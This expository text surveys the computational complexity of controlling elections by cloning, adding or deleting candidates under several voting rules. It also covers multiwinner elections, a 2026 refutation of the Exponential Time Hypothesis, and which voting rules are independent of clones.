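In the example, c only ties for first, as one of six candidates with 12 votes each. To win alone, c would need every clone to have at most 11 votes, which takes four clones of each rival, or six extra candidates. Voters would also have to split almost evenly among the clones. If they order the clones at random, the plan with five extra candidates gives c a tie for first only about 2% of the time.

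Elkind and colleagues prove that the chair can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired by entering enough clones that probably no two voters choose the same one. For a 90% chance, their method uses 15,600 clones of a and 11,900 of b. There are 780 pairs among a's 40 supporters, and each pair chooses the same clone with probability 1/15,600, so the chance that any pair does is at most 5%. The same bound holds for b.

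That recipe shows that high probabilities are possible, but it uses far more clones than necessary. Since c has 12 votes, c wins or ties as long as no clone gets more than 12. With eight clones of a and seven of b, which adds 13 candidates, this happens about 99% of the time.

No plurality election allows 1-successful cloning, meaning cloning that is certain to work, because a candidate's supporters might all rank the same clone first. If all 40 of a's supporters did so, that clone would have 40 votes, just as a did.

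Elkind and colleagues left open whether a fast method can find the cheapest plan under plurality for a given probability of winning between 0 and 1. The question still seems to be open, and the later studies that extend their model consider only plans that work for some order of the clones or for every order.

Adding a second round doesn't stop cloning. Under plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first places meet in a head-to-head contest. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 17 voters:

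| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | c, a, b, d |
| 3 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, a, d, c |
| 3 | d, a, b, c |

Candidate c reaches the runoff but loses it 9 to 8 against any opponent. If the chair enters c twice and c's eight supporters split evenly between the two clones, each clone gets four votes, both reach the runoff, and one of them wins, even though most voters rank c last. If the eight choose between the clones at random, they split evenly 27% of the time.

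### Veto

Under veto, the candidate ranked last by the fewest voters wins, so the chair clones their preferred candidate, c. If 13 voters rank c last, 14 clones of c are always enough for one to win or tie, because each voter ranks only one candidate last, which leaves at least one clone with no last places.

Often far fewer clones are enough. If the leader has four last places, three clones of c are enough, because they share 13 last places and at least one of them must have four or fewer. Two clones might fail, because the voters could split 7 to 6.

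Since this argument holds for every order of the clones, every candidate in every veto election can win or tie by 1-successful cloning. Planning is also easy for the chair. Cloning a rival never helps, so the chair only has to count the clones the favourite needs. If all the voters agreed on which clone was worst, two clones would always be enough.

### Borda

Under Borda, cloning can make c win, for some order of the clones, if and only if no single rival is above c on every ballot. In the earlier election with 21 voters, B leads with 44 points, followed by C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. Every voter prefers B to D, so any clone ranked below D on a ballot is also below B. B therefore gains a point whenever D does, and D can never catch up.

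A can catch up even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. If the chair adds three copies of A and all voters agree on which clone is best, that clone gains three points on every ballot and reaches 87. B gains three points only on the 13 ballots that rank B above A, and reaches 83. In general, each copy of the chair's favourite closes the gap to a rival by the number of voters who prefer the favourite to that rival. To find how many copies to add, the chair divides each gap by that number, rounds up, and takes the largest result. If every clone has the same price, no other plan is cheaper.

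If the voters disagree about how to rank the clones, each copy helps much less. When the chair clones only the favourite, each copy raises the clones' average score by half a point per voter, while a rival gains a point from every voter who prefers that rival to the favourite. The favourite is then sure to gain only on rivals it beats head to head, and it may lose ground to the others.

C beats B head to head by 11 to 10. If all voters agree on which clone is best, adding one copy of C is enough, and C beats B by 59 to 54. To guarantee at least a tie however voters order the clones, the chair needs eleven copies. C and its copies then average 153.5 points, so at least one of them has 154 or more, and B has exactly 154. With ten copies, voters could order the clones so that each got 143 points, one fewer than B. By the same reasoning, a chair can always guarantee at least a tie for a Condorcet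 winner by entering enough copies of it.

Cloning another candidate can work much better. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters. Three rank the candidates a, c, b, d, and one ranks them d, c, b, a. Candidate a has 9 points, c has 8, b has 4 and d has 3. Every voter ranks b immediately below c, so with each extra copy of b, c gains four points and a gains three. If the chair replaces b with three clones, c beats a by 16 to 15, however the voters order the clones.

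Cloning c can't guarantee this. With k extra copies, a has 9 + 3k points, while the clones of c average 8 + 2k, and the voters can order them so that each gets the average. Elkind and colleagues warn that random ordering also tends to give clones similar scores. With only four voters this warning is too strong, because the chair needs only one clone to score high enough. One extra copy of c produces a tie 12.5% of the time, three extra copies succeed 23% of the time, and a hundred clones would succeed more than 95% of the time. The warning holds in a large electorate, where chance differences between the clones' scores even out.

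The chair may therefore need to clone several candidates who stand between the favourite and its rivals on many ballots. Elkind and colleagues couldn't find a fast method for choosing them and called the question a challenging open problem. *The Complexity of Cloning Candidates in Multiwinner Elections* (Neveling and Rothe, 2020) settled it by proving that deciding whether 1-successful cloning is possible under Borda is NP-hard, even when clones are free.

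The proof uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of choosing triples that contain every element exactly once. Suppose there are 12 elements. The chair's favourite, p, starts 8 points behind a rival a and 2 points ahead of each of 12 candidates representing the elements. Each triple also has a candidate. Copying a triple's candidate brings p 2 points closer to a, but reduces p's lead over each of that triple's three element candidates by 2 points. The chair has to copy four triples' candidates for p to catch a. If two of those triples share an element, that element's candidate overtakes p. Copying anyone other than a triple's candidate makes p lose for some order of the clones, so p can be sure of a tie only if the copied triples form an exact cover.

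Prices can also make the problem hard under Borda. Elkind and colleagues consider a chair who can copy only certain candidates, where the first copy of each costs one unit and further copies are free. These prices are plausible if most of the expense is in working out the candidate's platform. For every triple, a ballot ranks c, the triple's candidate and the triple's three elements consecutively, in that order. Entering many copies of the triple's candidate lifts c past all three elements at once. If there are 12 elements and the budget covers four triples, the chair again has to solve the puzzle of covering every element with four triples. The order of the clones doesn't matter here, so the problem is NP-hard for every level of success, including 0+.

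### k-approval

When voters approve two or more candidates, clones of one candidate can take approvals away from others, as the extra Sony camera did to Nikon, so the chair can no longer deal with each rival separately.

The problem remains easy if at least one voter ranks c first and clones are free. The chair can then enter so many copies of everyone else that, for some order of the clones, no other candidate gets more than one approval. Elkind and colleagues prove that if nobody ranks c first, it is NP-hard to tell whether any set of clones would make c win for even one order.

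They use a puzzle called Dominating Set. Given a map of towns joined by roads, the task is to decide whether you can put fire stations in at most s towns so that every town has a station or is next to a town that has one. Take three towns in a row, North, Middle and South, and one station. The answer is yes, because a station in Middle serves all three. With two approvals per voter, the proof gives this election:

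| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for each town | that town | c |
| 32 | w | c |
| 2 for each direction of each road, 8 in all | a town | its neighbour |
| 91 | a town or w | a dummy candidate of their own |

Each town starts with 36 approvals, c has 35 and w has 34. If the chair enters several clones of Middle, they fill both places on every ballot that ranks Middle first, so North and South lose two approvals each and c loses one. The clones can share Middle's own approvals so that none has more than 34. The table shows the scores for the order that suits c best.

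| Cloned towns | c | w | North | Middle | South | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 36 | c loses |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | 34 | at most 34 | 34 | c ties |
| North | 34 | 34 | at most 34 | 34 | 36 | c loses to South |
| North and South | 33 | 34 | at most 34 | 32 | at most 34 | c loses to w |

c loses one approval for every town the chair clones, and w is so close behind that c can lose only one and still win. Any town that is neither cloned nor next to a cloned town stays ahead of c. The chair therefore has to find a town that serves the whole map. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on a large map with many stations.

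A reduction from Exact Cover shows that guaranteeing success for every order is also NP-hard. Cloning a triple again pushes c off one ballot and the triple's three elements off many.

The election above has 134 voters, and the clones of Middle help c only if the voters order them in the right way. A 0+-successful plan may have almost no chance of working in practice, so knowing that the 0+ problem is easy tells us little about whether a real chair would succeed. Knowing that it is hard is more informative, because it means the chair may be unable to find out whether any plan could work.

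### Rules based on head-to-head contests

Under maximin, a candidate's score is the number of voters who prefer them in their worst head-to-head contest, so cloning a rival can lower that rival's score if the clones beat one another in a circle. In the election with 21 voters, C has 11 points, B has 10, A has 8 and D has none. Suppose the chair replaces C with three clones x, y and z. If seven voters order them x, y, z, seven order them y, z, x, and seven order them z, x, y, each clone loses to another by 14 to 7. Each clone then has 7 points, and B wins with 10.

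As under Borda, a suitable order exists if and only if no rival stands above the favourite on every ballot, and the cheapest plan is easy to compute. But circles of this kind are rare when voters order clones at random, with a chance of about 8% in this example. Elkind and colleagues simulated the harder task of pushing a rival's score down to 1. They succeeded once in a million trials with five voters and 20 clones, and never with seven voters. As under plurality, cloning cannot guarantee a win because all voters may order the clones alike.

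Copeland's rule gives a candidate a point for every head-to-head win and subtracts one for every loss. Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a and b. Then a and d have 1 point each, while b and c have −1. Adding two copies of d helps c, who beats them, and hurts a and b, who lose to them. Adding two copies of c keeps d and its copies from overtaking c. The best clone of c then has at least 1 point, and no other candidate except c's clones can have more than 1, however the voters order the clones.

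The plan works because c beats d, and d beats both of the candidates who beat c. A candidate x *covers* c if x beats c and everyone c beats. The *uncovered set* contains the candidates nobody covers. With an odd number of voters, the chair can make c a Copeland winner by free cloning if and only if c isn't already winning and belongs to this set. The condition is the same for every level of success, from 0+ to 1, so under Copeland, whenever some plan might work, there is also a plan that is certain to work. With an even number of voters, there can be head-to-head ties, and some uncovered candidates can't win.

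It is therefore easy to find out whether c can win when the number of voters is odd. Finding the smallest number of extra candidates that c needs to win is NP-hard, again by a reduction from Exact Cover.

### Cloning compared with adding candidates

The table below shows how hard it is for a chair to plan a winning set of clones when every extra candidate costs the same. It follows the comparison by Elkind and colleagues, updated with Neveling and Rothe's result for Borda.

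| Rule | Adding spoilers from a pool | Cloning, for some order | Cloning, for every order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | NP-complete | easy | impossible |
| Plurality with runoff | NP-complete | easy | impossible |
| Maximin | NP-complete | easy | impossible |
| Veto | NP-complete | easy | easy |
| Borda | NP-complete | easy | NP-hard |
| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | NP-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard |
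| Copeland | NP-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The spoiler results use the unique-winner convention and the cloning results allow ties, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. Still, cloning is never harder than adding spoilers in this table. Elkind and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a theorist can place spoilers anywhere in the rankings to construct the hard instances a proof needs, while clones must stay next to the original candidate.

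Cloning is not a special case of adding candidates. Spoilers can appear anywhere in a voter's ranking, but their positions are fixed in advance, while clones must appear next to the original in an order that is left open. Elkind and colleagues proved that this freedom can itself make cloning hard by inventing a voting rule under which adding spoilers is easy but cloning is NP-hard.

Under this rule, the ballots encode two strings of zeros and ones. The order of the top two candidates on each ballot gives one digit of a proposed solution, and the order of the remaining candidates gives one digit of a puzzle. If the solution is correct, every candidate wins. Otherwise the winner is whoever the last voter ranks last. A chair who adds spoilers can't change how voters rank them and never needs more than four, so the chair can simply try every set of up to four. But a chair who clones the top candidate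 into two has to decide whether voters could order the clones in a way that encodes a correct solution, which is the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Nobody would use such a rule, but it shows that no efficient general method can turn cloning problems into spoiler problems unless P equals NP.

Elkind and colleagues also compare cloning with a model by Chevaleyre and colleagues, in which new candidates may join and each voter may rank them anywhere. The problem is to determine which existing candidates could still win. This is easy under 2-approval, where cloning is hard, but NP-complete under maximin, where cloning is easy if it only has to succeed for some order of the clones. Letting voters rank the new candidates more freely can therefore make the problem easier or harder.

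### Electing several winners

Neveling and Rothe applied the model to elections that fill several seats at once. They asked whether the chair can get the favourite or one of its clones onto a winning committee. Zorn later extended their paper and corrected one of its results.

| Rule | For some order | For every order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single vote: each voter names one candidate, and the top k are elected | easy | impossible |
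| Bloc voting: each voter approves k candidates, and the top k are elected | easy if clones are free, NP-hard at a fixed price | NP-hard |
| k-Borda: the k candidates with the highest Borda scores are elected | easy if clones are free or have a fixed price, NP-hard if prices vary | NP-hard |
| Single transferable vote | NP-hard | coNP-hard |

A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem for which a "no" answer is quick to confirm.

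For bloc voting with at least two seats, Neveling and Rothe had reported that cloning for some order was NP-hard even with free clones. Zorn found a mistake in the proof and a simple method that always works if the favourite is among the top k on at least one ballot. The chair leaves the top k candidates on that ballot uncloned and enters enough copies of everyone else that, in some order, no copy gets more than one approval. The k uncloned candidates have at least one approval each, so they can all take seats. The method fails under single-winner k-approval because those k candidates would be competing for one seat.

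The single transferable vote extends instant-runoff voting to several seats. With one seat it is independent of clones, so a party gains nothing by choosing its number of nominees strategically, as Berker and colleagues explain. This is no longer true with two seats. A candidate who reaches a quota of first places wins a seat. A quota of their ballots then leaves the count, and the surplus passes to the next choices.

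Suppose 14 voters fill two seats, so the quota is 5. Seven voters rank d first, of whom four have x next and three have y. Three other voters rank x first, and four rank y first. Candidate d takes a seat, and two of d's seven ballots remain as surplus. If both go to x, x has 5 and takes the other seat. If either goes to y, y takes that seat instead.

A chair who wants x to win can clone d. Suppose two of the voters who like d and x rank the first clone first, and d's other five supporters rank the second clone first. The second clone meets the quota exactly and wins a seat with no surplus. The first clone has only two votes and is eliminated, and both ballots pass to x, who is elected. Cloning the strongest candidate has let the chair choose which ballots count as surplus. Neveling and Rothe prove that choosing them well is NP-hard, even with two seats and no limit on the number of clones.

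Chamberlin–Courant rules judge a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member. Working out who wins under these rules is NP-hard, so planning clones is hard too. In the version based on approvals, a voter is satisfied if any committee member is among their top t candidates. The time needed to plan clones then has to grow steeply only with the number of voters, so a small group could still be vulnerable. In the version based on Borda scores, having few voters probably doesn't make planning easier. If prices vary, the same is true even with a single seat, when the rule is ordinary Borda.

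## Does computational difficulty protect elections?

Bartholdi and colleagues argued in 1992 that the power to change the candidate list is of little use to a chair who can't work out which candidates to add or delete. Choosing these candidates under plurality is NP-hard, and NP-hard problems apparently take exponential time, with no method much better than trying every possibility. Some voting rules might therefore resist control even by a chair "armed with a large computer and perfect information". The NP-hardness result is a theorem, but the claims about running time and resistance to control fail in many elections, including most elections for public office.

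### What NP-hardness promises

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that NP-hardness describes the worst case in large elections. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can solve the problem for every election, but one might fail only on a few contrived elections. They would have preferred a guarantee about typical elections, but they thought this was beyond the complexity theory of their time and said that nobody knows what a typical election is.

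They also noted that any problem with a limit on its size is technically easy, because a computer can check the finite number of possibilities. Only experiments could show how large an election must be before it becomes difficult to control. They thought even a small committee election might be difficult for a chair working with pencil and paper.

One argument that computational difficulty protects elections is that cryptographers had trusted NP-complete problems enough to build codes on them. The comparison overstates the protection, because the designer of a code can pick keys that are hard to break, but nobody picks an electorate to make its control problem hard.

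### Few candidates

Trying every list of spoilers takes almost no time with 10 possible spoilers. With 30 there are about 1.07 billion lists, and a computer that checks a million lists per second takes 18 minutes. With 50 it takes about 36 years.

A limit on additions makes this search faster. If the chair may add at most five candidates, there are 174,437 possible lists when choosing from 30 spoilers and about 2.4 million when choosing from 50. The same computer can check the 2.4 million in less than three seconds. A chair who wants to avoid attention will prefer short lists anyway.

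Elections for a mayor or a governor rarely have 30 plausible spoilers, so NP-hardness does not protect them. Bartholdi and colleagues partly conceded this for plurality, remarking that elections generally have far fewer candidates than voters, so planning a change to the candidates might take no more effort than the formally easy problem of planning a change to the voters.

### Few voters

A hiring committee has far more candidates than voters. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a university department with a handful of committee members and hundreds of applicants. Whoever shortens the list before the vote has an opportunity to control the election.

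Suppose a committee uses plurality and the chair can add any of 100 spoilers. A spoiler who gets no votes doesn't affect the result, and four voters can vote for at most four spoilers. With four voters, the chair therefore only needs to try sets of up to four spoilers, of which there are about 4.1 million. With ten voters, there are about 19 trillion sets of up to ten. This method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of voters, but the exponent grows with the number of voters.

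A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some method can solve it in time given by a function of one chosen number, the parameter, multiplied by a power of the input size that doesn't depend on the parameter. For example, if the parameter is the number of voters n, and a method takes 2ⁿ × m² steps for m candidates, then ten voters and 100 candidates would take about 10 million steps. A W[1]-hard problem has no such method unless FPT and W[1] are the same class, which theorists consider unlikely.

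Under plurality, the problem of making a chosen candidate p win by deleting other candidates is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of voters. An algorithm can try every possible set of voters who might end up voting for p. For each set, the chair must delete every candidate whom any of those voters ranks above p. If another candidate then has more votes than there are voters in the set, the chair must delete that candidate too, because further deletions can only add to that candidate's total. Every deletion is forced, so each set takes little time to check. With 20 voters there are about a million sets, however many candidates are running.

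Control by adding candidates requires choosing which ones to add, and Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is W[1]-hard. They start from the problem of picking one person from each of several teams so that everyone picked knows everyone else. Their proof represents each person as one spoiler candidate and each pair of acquaintances as two, one for each direction.

For the teams Red and Blue, one voter lists the Red members in order, each just above that member's links to Blue. A second voter uses the same order but places each member just below those links. If the chair adds Ann from Red and a link that starts from Ann, Ann gets one vote and the link gets the other. If the link starts from a different Red member, both voters choose the same spoiler, giving it one vote too many for the chair's favourite to win. The number of voters depends only on the number of teams, so a fast method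 for small electorates would solve the puzzle quickly whenever there are few teams.

The table gives the results of Chen and colleagues, who count a tie for first place as a win. "Fast" means FPT, and "Slower" means W[1]-hard but solvable in polynomial time for each fixed number of voters. The last four rows concern bundles, explained below.

| The chair's action | Plurality | Veto | k-approval, k ≥ 2 |
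| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding, to elect | slower | slower | slower |
| Deleting, to elect | fast | slower | slower |
| Adding, to block | fast | fast | fast |
| Deleting, to block | fast | fast | fast |
| Adding bundles, to elect | slower | slower | slower |
| Deleting bundles, to elect | NP-hard with 1 voter | NP-hard with 1 voter | NP-hard with 1 voter |
| Adding bundles, to block | fast | fast | slower |
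| Deleting bundles, to block | NP-hard with 3 voters | NP-hard with 1 voter | NP-hard with 2 voters |

Blocking a candidate is easier because many spoilers are interchangeable. If two spoilers rank above the relevant candidates on the same ballots, it doesn't matter which one the chair adds. Ten ballots have only 1,024 possible subsets, so with ten voters there are at most 1,024 kinds of spoiler, even if there are thousands of spoilers.

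Plurality and veto are both resistant in the ordinary sense, but they differ on deletion. Under veto, deleting a candidate whom some voters rank last gives those last places to other candidates, so the chair has to choose where they should go. Under Borda, it is NP-hard to make a chosen candidate win by adding or deleting candidates, even with ten voters.

### Candidates who come in bundles

A committee that drops one applicant for having too few publications may also have to drop everyone with fewer. Chen and colleagues call this kind of control combinatorial. Each candidate has a bundle of others who enter or leave at the same time, and the whole bundle counts as one change.

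Under plurality, control by deleting candidates can be hard even with a single voter if deleting one candidate also deletes others. Suppose the voter ranks 12 candidates above p and several below, and deleting any of the lower candidates also deletes some of the 12. To elect p, the chair must remove all 12 with at most k such deletions. This is the NP-hard problem Set Cover, which asks whether at most k of the given sets together contain every element.

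The hardness depends on bundles that overlap in complicated ways. In the publications example, every bundle contains all the weaker applicants, so the bundles are nested. Making several deletions has the same effect as making only the largest, and the chair only has to choose a cutoff. Complicated overlaps could arise if the committee had many separate reasons for excluding people.

### Voters on a line

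In political elections, voters often judge candidates by their position between left and right. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes them less and less in both directions from that voter's favourite. No voter then ranks both extremes above the centre.

The preferences of the 21 voters from the first section are not single-peaked. Some rank A last and some rank D last, so A and D would have to be at the two ends of the line. The eight voters who rank A first would then all have to rank A's neighbour second, but three rank B second and five rank C second.

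Candidate control under plurality is computationally easy when preferences are single-peaked. A voter who prefers a candidate to the nearest rival on each side also prefers that candidate to everyone further away, so a candidate's vote depends only on those two neighbours. For example, a newcomer between the centrist and the right-winger does not change the left-winger's vote. In the Hitting Set proof, by contrast, each spoiler takes the votes of an arbitrary set of voters.

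The chair first chooses p's neighbours, which fixes p's score. The chair then works outwards in both directions, adding one neighbour at a time and checking that nobody's score exceeds p's. For each pair of neighbours, the chair only needs to remember the way of getting that far with the fewest changes, because later choices don't affect the scores of candidates behind the pair. With 50 candidates there are 19,600 possible sets of three neighbours, compared with about a thousand trillion possible lists of candidates.

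Rothe and Schend credit Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues with showing in 2011 that manipulation and control can lose their NP-hardness when the electorate is single-peaked. Their paper's title calls this protection "the shield that never was", which is fair if the electorate is exactly single-peaked.

In a large electorate, a few voters will always break the pattern, but the chair can often work around them. Suppose ten voters don't fit on the line. If the chair ignores them and finds a list on which p leads every rival by more than ten votes, p wins however those ten vote. The method may miss lists with smaller margins, but a chair who relies on opinion polls would want a comfortable margin anyway.

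### Settling for a longer list

A campaign manager who can't find the shortest list of changes might accept one that is somewhat longer. Some NP-hard problems become easy when a near-optimal solution is enough. For Vertex Cover, which is Hitting Set with two elements in every set, a fast method always finds a solution at most twice as large as the smallest one.

Bui and colleagues work out when such approximations exist for plurality. Accepting a longer list doesn't help a chair who adds candidates, or one who deletes them to block someone, because finding any list that works is NP-hard. Deleting candidates to elect someone is the exception, because removing everybody else always works and the only question is how many deletions are needed.

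They connect this question to a problem called Minimum k-Union, in which you choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as few elements as possible. In the example with 21 voters, D gets a voter's support only if the chair removes everyone that voter ranks above D. Seven voters rank only B above D, and six rank both B and C above D. Removing B alone gets D seven votes, which is too few because A has eight. The chair therefore has to remove C as well, which gives D 13 votes. In general, the chair must choose k ballots that together have as few candidates as possible above the favourite.

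According to Bui and colleagues, a fast method exists whose error factor grows no faster than some power of the size of the election. They also give a lower bound on the factor that grows like a fourth root. If the best plan removes six candidates and the factor is 10, the method may produce a plan that removes 60, and a chair who can remove that many has little need for the method.

Approximation therefore does little to weaken the 1992 argument for plurality. But these results concern the worst case, and a chair with a short list of candidates can find the best plan by trying every option.

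### Tests on random elections

Rothe and Schend (2012) ran what they describe as the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. They set the number of voters and the number of candidates each to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and generated 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. Their program tried the most promising changes first and stopped searching after ten minutes.

They generated votes in two ways. In the first, every ranking was equally likely for every voter. In the second, which they called Two Mainstreams, they drew two rankings at random to represent two currents of opinion. Each voter had a one-third chance of holding the first, a one-third chance of holding the second, and a one-third chance of holding some other ranking.

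The table shows their results for plurality. "Successes" gives the lowest and highest shares, across the 36 sizes, of elections in which the program found a way to control the outcome. "Unfinished" gives the share of all elections in which it ran out of time.

| The chair's action | Successes, random votes | Unfinished | Successes, Two Mainstreams | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding, to elect | 0–20% | 50% | 0–3% | 34% |
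| Adding, to block | 70–99% | 7% | 47–60% | 25% |
| Deleting, to elect | 5–66% | 37% | 22–40% | 35% |

Rothe and Schend conclude that a chair can often control an election in practice despite NP-hardness. The middle row supports this well, since the chair usually blocked the chosen candidate by adding others. The first row is more ambiguous. In small elections the program finished and usually found that no list would work, so the votes themselves protected the election, but in large elections it often ran out of time.

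Under fallback voting with random votes, the program settled every election with 16 candidates and up to 64 voters. With 32 candidates and only four voters, it stopped without an answer in 453 of 500 elections. An exhaustive search fails at about this size, but a more efficient program might not. For plurality, for example, the shortcut for four voters described above reduces the search among 32 spoilers to 41,449 lists.

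The success rates are lower bounds, because some elections for which the search did not finish may have had a solution. The rates also depend on the model used to generate the votes. Evenly spread votes produce close races, in which small changes matter more. In most cases, Rothe and Schend found fewer successes when the votes followed two currents of opinion. Real electorates may differ from both models.

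### Candidates who appear one at a time

All the results so far assume that the chair sees the full list of possible candidates before acting. In many searches, candidates come forward one by one, and the chair has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe studied this version, in which the chair wants a guarantee that the winner will be acceptable whatever happens later.

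For some voting rules this makes the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and it includes every problem in NP. Like a player in a board game, the chair must make each decision so that a good reply remains for every later development. Many generalised board games are also PSPACE-complete.

Under plurality, however, the chair's problem is solvable in polynomial time when the chair doesn't know the future, although it is NP-hard when the chair knows everything in advance. A chair who doesn't know the future needs a plan that works against every possible newcomer, rather than just one list that works. Checking for such a plan can be easier because so few plans meet the requirement. A chair who can't get a guarantee may still have a good chance of success, so neither result shows how often a real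 chair would succeed.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second step of the 1992 argument, that NP-complete problems need exponential time, was too strong as a general rule even before 2026. For example, finding a round trip through every point of a planar network is NP-complete, but some methods take only about 2^√n steps for n points.

For 3-SAT, theorists had a more precise conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 refuted it. According to Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, the running time is a polynomial multiplied by

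2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O hides a constant factor. The day after OpenAI's release, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the proof has a machine-checked version.

The gain grows extremely slowly with n. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is no smaller than n until n passes 65,536, and it falls to half of n only when n has 78 digits.

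The new method also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. To use it on another problem, you have to translate that problem into 3-SAT, and the translation may need many more variables than the original had. Fortnow notes that this is why the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that Vertex Cover does get a faster method, but several related problems that require the chosen points to form a connected network apparently don't, because the natural translation needs about n log n variables and the extra factor of log n cancels the gain.

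The natural translation of a plurality control problem into a formula needs many more variables than there are spoilers, because it has to record whether each spoiler runs, whom each voter then supports, and how the votes add up. The number of variables therefore grows with the number of voters as well as spoilers. With 30 spoilers and 1,000 voters, the formula has thousands of variables, while the chair can solve the problem directly by trying all 1.07 billion lists of spoilers.

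The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the support for a lower limit on the chair's work. Vertex Cover is a special case of Hitting Set, and the 1992 proof turns each element of a Hitting Set problem into one spoiler. Together with the hypothesis, these two facts would have shown that choosing among m spoilers takes time exponential in m. That may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

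A slightly weaker limit still holds if an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is true. Under this hypothesis, no method solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive limits for other problems from the hypothesis. If a fast translation turns every 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem, with size about s^b, then no method solves that problem in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps, so a larger b gives a weaker limit.

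In the chain from 3-SAT through Vertex Cover to plurality, the number of spoilers grows only in proportion to s, so b is 1. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method can choose among m spoilers in 2^(m^0.99) steps times a polynomial. For large m, no computer could carry out that many steps.

The labels "resistant" and "vulnerable" don't depend on either hypothesis, because they refer to polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open. The results for few voters rest on the separate assumption that FPT and W[1] differ. Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but nobody has shown the reverse. The refutation of the hypothesis therefore removes one reason to believe that the two classes differ, but doesn't show that they are the same.

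## Which voting rules are unaffected by exact clones?

Some voting rules make certain changes to the candidate list useless, whereas computational difficulty can at most stop a chair from finding a change that works. Under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, adding or removing a clone can't help or hurt any candidate outside the clone set.

### Two conditions

Tideman calls a rule independent of clones if it meets two conditions for every clone set K and every member x of K:

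- Some member of K wins if and only if some member of K wins once x has left the ballot.
- A candidate outside K wins if and only if that candidate wins once x has left the ballot.

Berker and colleagues use an example with 12 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

The only non-trivial clone set is a1 and a2. Under plurality, b wins with 4 votes, against 3 for a1, 2 for a2 and 3 for c. If a2 leaves, a1 has 5 votes and wins. Plurality therefore breaks both conditions.

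Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify the independence-of-clones conditions by imagining each candidate at a point in a space of attributes. If several candidates stand at the same point, no voter ranks anyone else between them. A good rule should pick the same point however many candidates stand there.

A stronger requirement is that no losing candidate ever affects the result. No rule can meet it if the rule always elects exactly one candidate and follows the majority in two-way races. Among a1, b and c in the example, a1 beats b by 8 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats a1 by 7 to 5. If a1 wins the three-way race, c would have won without b. If b wins, a1 would have won without c, and if c wins, b would have won without a1.

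Tideman checked 13 existing rules and found that only two, instant-runoff voting and GOCHA, were independent of clones. GOCHA declares a tie whenever there is a majority cycle at the top. Maximin came close, since adding a single twin does not affect it. One of any two twins at least ties with the other and so keeps its worst result, but three clones can beat one another in a cycle and all lose points. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), most well-studied rules that use rankings are not independent of clones.

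### Instant-runoff voting

In the example, a2 drops out first, and both of a2's votes pass to a1. That leaves a1 with 5 votes, b with 4 and c with 3. Then c drops out and a1 beats b by 8 to 4. If a2 never runs, the count starts at 5, 4 and 3 and continues in the same way.

This works for any clone set. When a clone drops out while others remain, all its votes pass to other clones, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. An outsider who drops out while several clones remain has no more votes than any single clone, so that outsider would also have dropped out if one clone had held all the clones' votes. Once only one clone is left, the count is the same as if no other clone had run. Ties for last place need extra care, and Tideman suggests following every possible way of breaking them.

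### Ranked pairs

Tideman wanted a rule that was independent of clones and also elected the Condorcet winner whenever there was one. His ranked pairs rule starts with the head-to-head results and sorts them by margin:

| Result | Votes | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a2 beats a1 | 9 to 3 | 6 |
| b beats c | 9 to 3 | 6 |
| a1 beats b, and a2 beats b | 8 to 4 | 4 |
| c beats a1, and c beats a2 | 7 to 5 | 2 |

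The rule goes down the list and accepts each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. The first four results give the ranking a2, a1, b, c. The rule then discards c's two wins, because c is already below both a1 and a2, and elects a2. If either clone leaves the ballot, the other wins.

Every clone has the same margin against any outsider, so the results of a1 and a2 against b are adjacent in the list. The clones are also adjacent in the final ranking, and the contests between them affect only their order relative to each other.

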